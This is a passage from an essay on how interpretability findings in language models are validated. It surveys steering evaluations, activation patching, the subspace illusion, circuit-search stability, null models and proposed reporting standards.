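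The evidence on whether multiple-choice results carry over to open-ended text is mixed. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) used GPT-4 to rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10. The method that did best on multiple choice, adding the difference between two average activations, also did best on most of the open-ended datasets and came second on the rest. But *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) argues that scores based on answer choices don't capture steering in open-ended text.

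Both can be right, because one result concerns the ranking of methods and the other the size of the effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measured open-ended effects for three behaviours that it had also steered on multiple-choice questions. The average behaviour scores were:

| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
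| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as intended. But steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal, and steering either towards or against hallucination increased hallucination. Before scoring, the researchers removed 12 of 288 sets of three responses because at least one response in each set hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven from steering against refusal and five from steering towards hallucination. A test that has the model choose between two letters can't detect this failure to stop.

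Multiple-choice tests are therefore reasonable for comparing methods quickly, or when the deployed model will be answering multiple-choice questions. To support a claim about behaviour in general, researchers need to score open-ended responses with and without steering along the same direction, and count the unusable ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also calls for measuring text quality and unintended side effects.

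### Which prompts enter the test

Some experiments use only prompts that the model answers correctly. This makes sense for studying how the model reaches right answers, since a model that can't do a task may have no mechanism for it. But excluding the other prompts can also remove evidence against an explanation.

Suppose a model is asked who gives the apple and always answers with the first name in the sentence. It is right on "John gives the apple to Mary" and wrong on "John gets the apple from Mary". Keeping only the prompts it answers correctly removes every prompt of the second type. The hypothesis that the model identifies the giver then predicts all the remaining answers. If the two types are equally common, that hypothesis predicts only half the answers in the full set, while the first-name rule predicts all of them. A stricter filter that required correct answers to both the original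 and the altered sentence would expose the problem, because no pairs would pass.

Results on prompts the model answers correctly should therefore come with the share of prompts kept and the same metric computed on all prompts. It also helps to report separately whether the explanation predicts the model's mistakes. GPT-2 XL, for example, answered only 49.0% of Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts correctly, so restricting the test to correct answers would have discarded about half the prompts.

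Results also depend on how researchers alter the prompts. Random noise can push a model into states that it never reaches in normal use, which was also the problem with greying out parts of photographs. On ordinary sentences, the heads that copy names gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise added to the repeated name, they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that influence these name-copying heads gave a patching score of 0.49 with noise, compared with 1.04 when Zhang and Nanda swapped one name for another.

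They recommend swapping words where possible, because this keeps the altered sentence as natural as the original. But the results depend on which words are swapped. Swapping the repeated name revealed only one of the three main name-copying heads, while changing the two earlier names revealed all three with nearly all their methods.

### The subspace illusion

Patching a whole head or layer is a blunt test, so researchers often look for a single direction within it. If v is a direction of length one, patching from sentence A into sentence B along v gives

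patched B = B + (p_A − p_B)v

where p_A and p_B measure how far the two activations extend along v. A computer can search for the v that changes the output most reliably. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that the search can succeed with a direction the model doesn't normally use.

An invented layer with two coordinates shows how. The first coordinate distinguishes the sentences, but the rest of the model ignores it. The second controls the output, but is 0 for both sentences. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (−1, 0), and let v be halfway between the two axes, (1, 1)/√2. Then p_A − p_B is √2, and

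patched B = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if the model had used the information from A. In normal use, neither sentence changes that coordinate. Copying A's entire activation into B would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in the two-name task. DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although Wang and colleagues' analysis had given that layer a negligible role. Many directions in an MLP layer's internal activations can't affect its output, so suitable combinations are easy to find. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same information in the model's main stream of activations, and further experiments on the mechanism supported it. DAS can therefore find real representations, but a successful search doesn't distinguish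 them from illusory ones.

They found the same problem in factual recall. Patching along one direction has nearly the same effect as a small, targeted change to the weights. This could explain how earlier researchers edited facts in layers that apparently didn't store them.

To infer from a patching experiment that a model uses a direction, we must assume that the patch acts only through the model's normal route. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. They also argue that an explanation found by DAS still predicts and controls the model's behaviour.

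That last argument is a good defence if the aim is control, because a steering direction can work by an unusual route, but it doesn't support a claim about where the model stores the names' positions. Makelov and colleagues concede that a layer could contain two real representations whose effects normally cancel out, so finding no effect from patching the whole layer isn't conclusive. They consider this unlikely because the cancellation would have to occur in nearly every MLP layer between two parts of the model that exchange information.

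### Maps that can fit anything

DAS normally rotates the activations, so it can find only information that the model stores linearly. Sutter and colleagues allow reversible maps that can also bend and rearrange the space. They prove that, under certain conditions, such a map can make any network appear to implement any algorithm for its task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations, every answer can be reached from each layer, and the network solves the task.

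The proof works because the activations identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can in effect use them to look up the two sentences involved in a swap and compute the algorithm's answer. It can then select an activation that makes the network output that answer, in which case the map has performed the computation credited to the network.

The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, but experiments have tested them. On the two-name task, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. They also fitted two small trained models that had never learned the task. In an experiment with small networks and a yes-or-no task, they exceeded 80% accuracy on random weights.

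Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the maps on different sentences, but the same names could appear in both. When they tested with entirely new names, the flexible map failed on the random network but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Much of the map's success on the random network therefore came from learning particular names, a shortcut similar to the one available to the probes for comparing numbers. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that it will generalise to new inputs.

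Restricting the maps to rotations and reflections made the test much more discriminating. On the two-name task, accuracy then roughly followed the model's own performance during training. Sutter and colleagues also trained small networks to use one of two rules that always give the same output. With the restricted maps, the rule in use scored about 100% and the other scored 75% or 65%, depending on which rule the network had learned. With flexible maps, both rules scored nearly 100%.

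The restricted test assumes that models store the relevant information in linear directions. If that is false, the test can miss a real mechanism. Even restricted maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can add something the model lacks. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks revealed the same trade-off in probes.

### Several explanations for one network

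A test can also accept many explanations at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that could connect inputs to output.

The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 valid ways per circuit to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that might implement each one. They found 159 places with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

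The disagreement is somewhat smaller than the numbers imply. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a rival explanation, so two circuits can count separately even if they differ only by one unnecessary connection. XOR is also an easy function to match, since two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 possible functions. But neither point explains why two different algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly.

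The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

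More than one explanation can pass the same intervention experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes much of this problem to overdetermination, in which several pathways in a network are each enough to produce the same behaviour. A circuit can then be sufficient without being the one that matters most. Removing a pathway may also have no effect because another compensates, so the lack of an effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the removed pathway.

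### Circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two came from models that researchers had built to contain a known circuit, and four came from ordinary trained models. An ideal circuit should perform as well as the whole model, leave nothing useful behind when removed, and contain no unnecessary connections:

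| Circuit | Performs like the model | Nothing useful left behind | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Completing Python documentation | No | No | Yes |
| Choosing between two names | No | No | No |
| Choosing a later year | No | No | No |

The first two tests assume a circuit is ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a circuit can pass because the data are too weak to reveal a difference. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. The failures are more informative than the passes. About 20% of the connections in the two-name circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, could be removed without making the circuit a worse match for the model.

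Shi and colleagues then compared each circuit with 100 random ones, built from complete paths through the same model. The two-name and year circuits matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The two-name circuit that Wang and colleagues found therefore captured something real about the model, even though it failed all three ideal tests.

For the same two tasks, Shi and colleagues found that removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit. This happened when they replaced the removed activations with ones from altered prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

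Beating random circuits can also be too easy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 beat every random set. A random set of connections may not link the input to the output, so this result rules out very little and can't show which of the 75 circuits is best. The usual measure of how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that this measure could favour the worse of two circuits of the same size from the same search method.

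Searching also gives the chosen circuit an advantage over a random one, because the best of thousands of candidates is more likely to score well by luck than a single random circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) corrects for this by swapping the labels within pairs of prompts and repeating the whole selection procedure. The result with the real labels has to stand out from the best results the search finds with swapped labels. The paper notes that the selected parts can pass this test without being minimal or unique.

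Few studies state the assumptions that would connect such scores to a claim about mechanism. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating them. Five treated a good validation score as causal support without discussing what else had to be true, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the practice is. A second audit of 30 papers found no such section either, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear.

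## What would a stronger validation protocol require?

Researchers would need to rule out the ordinary explanations for a high score before accepting the one they hoped for. The faults of the analogy test show what to rule out, because each has a counterpart in current methods:

| Fault in the analogy test | Counterpart in current methods | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The search barred the input words, usually including its own first choice | Patching scores that compare only two output tokens, or tests that keep only correctly answered prompts | Report the score with every answer and prompt allowed |
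| The right answer was often the nearest neighbour of b | Saliency maps that score well by marking the centre of the photograph | Run a baseline without the claimed ingredient |
| Offsets between two classes of words looked parallel even for wrong pairs | Probes for latitude that mostly identify the country | Shuffle the pairings within matched classes |
| Blind guessing was the standard of comparison | Probes and latent descriptions that score nearly as well on random networks | Repeat the analysis on a null model |
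| The words in a pair differed in several ways at once | Evaluation-awareness probes that detect a multiple-choice layout | Vary the concept and the confound separately |
| Geography made up over half of the benchmark | Average description scores that give single-word latents full credit | Report each category |
| The answer changed with the example pair | Probe directions that change with the wording of the prompts | Repeat with other examples, samples and seeds, and give an interval |
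| The relations that worked best weren't typical | Lie detectors that do badly on new kinds of lie | Test on kinds of data held out of training |
| Nobody knew how the embedding stored a relation | Nobody has a list of a language model's true features or circuits | Try the method on a model with a planted mechanism |

### The checks in order

The cheaper checks mostly come first, because a failure there may change the claim before anyone pays for the rest.

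1. State the claim and the result that would refute it. "The model represents sarcasm" is too vague to fail. "A linear probe on layer 8 separates sarcastic from sincere posts better than word counts do" can fail.
2. Report the unrestricted score, with every token allowed as an answer and the model's mistakes included. If the claim is only about a choice between two answers, report the restricted score beside it.
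3. Run the best simple method that lacks the claimed ingredient, and tune it as carefully as the method under test. For offsets, this is the nearest-neighbour baseline that Linzen proposed. For a claim about context, it could be averaged word embeddings.
4. If the claim is about which item belongs with which, shuffle the pairings within matched classes. For a probe that predicts where places are, this means shuffling the true coordinates among places in the same country. A probe that had learned only countries would score about as well against the shuffled coordinates.
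5. Repeat the whole analysis on a null model, including any choice of the best layer or setting. The null model should keep whatever the claim doesn't credit to training. If the claim is about what the layers compute, for example, it should keep the trained embeddings.
6. Cross the concept with its likely confounds, so that each layout, source and length occurs both with and without the concept.
7. Report each category as well as the average.
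8. Give an interval for the difference between the method and its strongest baseline, not only for each score.
9. Test on data from a different source, and run the baselines there too.
10. Apply the method to a model with a known mechanism, and count its false findings as well as its correct ones.

A probe could pass all of these checks while reading information that the model never uses. A claim that the model uses the information also needs an intervention, and the intervention's score needs the same checks.

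### An invented example

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell sarcastic posts from sincere ones on a film forum, then tests it on posts about politics. All the numbers here are invented:

| What is scored | Score |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 |
| Best of 20 random networks, film posts | 0.79 |
| Word counts alone, film posts | 0.84 |
| Probe, film posts | 0.91 |
| Probe, political posts | 0.68 |

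The probe beats chance by 0.41, but a baseline that uses only word counts beats chance by 0.34. The remaining 0.07 is the evidence that the model's activations hold information beyond vocabulary. With a few hundred test posts, some of that difference could be noise, so the researcher should resample the posts many times and recompute both scores on each sample.

None of the 20 random networks matches the trained one, so p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If the researcher tried every layer of the trained network and reported the best, the researcher needs to do the same for each random network. Otherwise the comparison favours the trained network.

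The fall to 0.68 could mean that the probe learned the film forum's vocabulary, or that sarcasm about politics is harder to detect. The word-count score on political posts would help to separate these explanations. A score of 0.53 would show that the probe learned something beyond vocabulary that still works on political posts, while a score of 0.70 would give no evidence of this.

If the interval for the 0.07 excludes zero, the researcher may claim that a linear probe on this model separates sarcastic from sincere film posts better than word counts do, and that training made the difference easier to read. The researcher should add that the probe does much worse on political posts. The results don't show that the model has a general representation of sarcasm. Training the probe on several sources and testing it on another would test that. The results also don't show that the model uses the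 information when it replies. To test that, the researcher could remove the probe's direction and check whether replies to sarcastic posts change more than after removing other directions that carry as much of the activations' variation.

### Measuring uncertainty

Researchers usually report one circuit from one sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuit changes with the sample. They drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, with replacement, and repeated the search on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index:

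Jaccard index = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Averaged over three language models and three tasks, the index was 0.56. Two circuits of 20 connections each would have that index if they shared about 14. The index was higher when the researchers generated new prompts (0.79) or paraphrased the old ones (0.80). Resampling may explain part of the difference, since drawing with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals.

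Some of the instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues computed each connection's exact effect on each prompt in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With a fast approximation that many circuit searches use, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

The settings of the search can matter even more. On the task of choosing a later year, Méloux and colleagues changed how the search combined scores across prompts and which activations it used as replacements. In one Llama model, this turned a circuit of 28 connections into one of 10, with only about three in common. Yet the circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, so comparing error rates would not have shown how different the circuits were.

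Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. To exceed 0.8, two circuits of 20 connections would have to share at least 18. The average is useful to report, but the index weights every connection equally, so a circuit could fail because its minor connections vary, even if its main ones stay the same. A circuit could also pass because the search method makes the same mistake on every resample.

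Intervention scores have a further problem, because researchers often watch a score as the experiment runs and stop when it looks good. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that they fixed the number of runs in advance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks. The best of them can be explained as a bet. For each possible value m of the true average score, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against m. After scores B₁, B₂ and so on, the gambler has

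capital = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(B₂ − m)) × …

where each bet λ may depend only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval contains every m for which the capital is still below 20.

Asiaee tested this on circuits for the two-name task in GPT-2 small, using the patching score clipped to the range 0 to 1. Certifying that a circuit of 13 attention heads had an average score of at least 0.90 took 102 samples, compared with 1,875 for a simpler interval that also allows repeated checking. Certification is therefore practical for a model of this size. But a circuit of only three heads passed the same threshold after 110 samples, so passing is weak evidence of which circuit is the better explanation.

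A certified score can also measure the wrong thing. In the invented example where the patched model answered "the" instead of "Mary", the patching score was 0.83, and more runs would only have made that figure more precise. The score also depends on which interventions are used. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee removed half of the units in one layer and swapped the activations of the rest between images. The reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Anyone claiming "high fidelity" therefore has to state which swaps the claim covers. Asiaee acknowledges that certification can't establish whether an explanation captures the causal structure of interest.

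### Models with a planted mechanism

Researchers can check a method directly if they already know the mechanism. The compiler Tracr makes this possible by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that results on such artificial models may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

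*InterpBench* (2024) tries to make planted mechanisms more realistic. It trains networks from random weights so that swapping activations inside them has the same effect as the matching swap in a compiled model. The trained networks have a known circuit, but their weights and activations resemble those of ordinary networks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds labels to this collection, giving 84 circuits with 163 components whose roles are known from the original programs. An AI agent has to work out what each component of a circuit does. Researchers can then check its explanation against the program instead of judging whether it sounds right.

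The networks are still small. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) trained planted models in a similar way, with two to six layers and two to eight attention heads. GPT-2 small, itself tiny by current standards, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Training by swaps may also favour methods that test by swaps, because the planted circuit was built to respond correctly to swaps. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that a method works on a large one. Failure is more informative, because if a method misses a small circuit that was built to be found, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere.

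Planted circuits can also test the scores that researchers use to choose between explanations. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* started from ten planted circuits and four that researchers had identified in ordinary language models. It swapped parts of each circuit for other parts of the model to make many altered circuits of the same size, then judged each one by how often its answer matched the full model's on new prompts. The planted circuits themselves matched at least 97% of the time, which suggests that agreement with the full model is a reasonable standard.

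They then checked how often the usual faithfulness score, which compares output probabilities, preferred the worse of two altered circuits. To run a circuit alone, a researcher has to replace the signals from the rest of the model. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the score ranked wrongly with three kinds of replacement:

| Task | Activations from another prompt | Average activations | Zeros |
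|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Choosing a later year | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Forming acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Planted circuit with most errors under zeros | 3.0 | 7.7 | 70.2 |
| Planted circuit with fewest errors under zeros | 1.5 | 8.2 | 8.4 |

The last two columns partly measure disagreement between kinds of replacement. The researchers always used activations from other prompts to decide which circuit was worse, and that choice could itself be at fault. The first column is a fairer test because both measurements use the same kind of replacement. In that column, the error rate was at most 16.3% on each of the 14 tasks. It was higher, between 13.2% and 24.4%, when the circuits came from four automatic search methods applied to the ordinary language models.

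The researchers attribute the wrong rankings to the replaced signals, which make the rest of the model work under abnormal conditions. They selected 100 wrongly ranked pairs, and restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of them. This supports their explanation for those pairs but doesn't show how often the explanation holds. Reports of a circuit's score should state the kind of replacement used, and preferably include results for more than one kind.

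### What recent proposals ask authors to report

Several recent papers would make such information a normal part of publication. They differ in what they consider the main fault.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the evidence for an interpretability claim often fits several explanations. The paper asks researchers to specify the behaviour and inputs they are explaining, the interventions the explanation must predict, the kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They should then report how much error the best explanation leaves, whether other explanations fit equally well, how uncertain the result is and how it compares with null models. They should also say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

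The paper gives a small example of evidence that fits several explanations. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does one containing only B. These circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. If the experimenter sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both.

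Until someone runs those tests, the experimenter should report that either pathway is enough. Adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In this example the experimenter knew which units to change, but in a large network, finding the interventions that distinguish two explanations may be the hardest part.

Lin and Liu concentrate on unstated assumptions. Economists who claim that a policy caused an effect have to explain why nothing else could have caused it, and Lin and Liu want a similar rule for interpretability. Their May 2026 proposal has five requirements:

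1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

For the two-name circuit, one such assumption is that patching doesn't activate a parallel route through the model. Makelov and colleagues later showed that it can.

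Lin and Liu's logical argument is stronger than their audits and doesn't depend on the audits' numbers. Only one person coded the first ten papers. Two people coded the next 30, but they often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements.

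*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that a single round of peer review isn't enough. It describes two reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, where reviewing continues after publication. Guidelines would develop from the practices that proved useful there, and a record would show which claims depend on which evidence. The platform is still a proposal, so no results yet show that it would catch errors sooner.

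In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. In their example from neuroscience, silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions, so its effect didn't reveal what the silenced region normally does. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting, before an intervention, which later steps it should change and which it should leave alone.

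Both papers warn against treating their advice as a checklist. Lan and colleagues say that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Hu and colleagues want researchers to revisit earlier questions as evidence accumulates, including whether a neuron, a circuit or a larger pattern is the right thing to study. The ten checks given earlier carry the same risk, because a researcher could complete all of them with a weak baseline and an irrelevant null model.

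### Objections

Some researchers will object to the amount of compute required. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many checks need no retraining, since resampling can reuse stored activations and a researcher can randomise part of a network and run it once. This is a good answer for probes, but it is less convincing for sparse autoencoders, where each null model needs a newly trained autoencoder, and for exact measurements of circuits, which Méloux and colleagues had enough compute to run only on GPT-2 small. Researchers with large models may have to run the full set of checks on a smaller model and only the least compute-intensive ones on the large model.

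A null model that is easy to compute can also be the wrong one for the claim being tested. The Dead Salmons paper suggests randomly rotating a layer's activations, which takes almost no computation. But a rotation preserves all distances and angles, so an ordinary linear probe trained on the rotated activations would score about the same. Rotation can therefore test a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes them together, but not whether a linear probe is detecting something that training created.

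A null model may also be too strict. For example, a trained layer can score the same as random layers on parts of speech and still encode that information. Researchers can address this by matching the null model to the claim rather than dropping it. Testing a property that can't be read from individual words also helps, because a random network should have less of an advantage there.

Strict standards might also discourage exploration, since nobody can specify a null model for a pattern that nobody has noticed yet. The Dead Salmons paper exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and Lan and colleagues say that a new field benefits from starting without fixed rules. Problems arise when other people repeat an exploratory result as an established one, as happened with "king − man + woman = queen". Researchers can reduce that risk by exploring only part of their data and labelling the result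 as a hypothesis until they have tested it on the rest.

Some people would judge methods by usefulness alone, which is reasonable as long as they claim only usefulness. An engineer may not care what a probe detects if it catches more harmful requests than the alternatives do, and usefulness was a fair way to choose between word embeddings for a search engine. But tests of usefulness also need baselines and uncertainty intervals. Sparse autoencoder probes looked slightly useful on one dataset until Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with a stronger ordinary probe. Users also need to test a detector on new kinds of data, because one that works for an unknown reason may stop working without warning when its inputs change.

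### Do researchers adopt such checks?

The history of the analogy test suggests that publishing a better check isn't enough. Linzen proposed simple baselines in 2016, and Rogers and colleagues showed a year later how strongly the results depend on similarity. Yet a blog post from the eScience Center (2019) was still explaining that king − man + woman is closest to "king". Its author had seen many courses and tutorials that didn't mention the exclusion rule, and finally learned about it from one of the better online courses.

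Anna Rogers discussed the problem the same year in a blog post, *On word analogies and negative results in NLP*, which Fournier and colleagues cite for the observation that many of the test's known issues had been ignored. In 2020, Fournier and colleagues declared the test "deprecated" and recommended measuring pairing consistency instead. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021) still described analogy tests as "appealing" despite their limitations, and used analogies to evaluate language models. Theorists were also still trying to explain why embeddings scored well, but Fournier and Dunbar objected that even a correct explanation would be unsatisfying because the test wasn't a useful measure.

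One plausible reason, suggested by the link between analogies and negative results in Rogers's title, is that researchers can try to improve a benchmark score, whereas a critique gives them nothing new to build. The test was also easy to run, and its best example was easy to remember. These are guesses about motives, and nobody has measured how much each one mattered.

Some checks did spread. Mahajan and colleagues reported the nearest-neighbour baseline beside the analogy score in 2025, nine years after Linzen asked for it. The randomisation test for saliency maps is still in use, though *Disentangling Visual Transformers* drew a stronger conclusion from it than the test can support.

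Software probably had more influence than any of the critiques. The usual packages automatically exclude the input words, so a student who types in the famous example gets "queen" and has no reason to suspect that "king" ranked first. If the same command also printed the unrestricted answer and the nearest neighbour of b, the student would see both problems without reading a paper about them. Libraries for probing and patching could likewise report a baseline and a null model by default.
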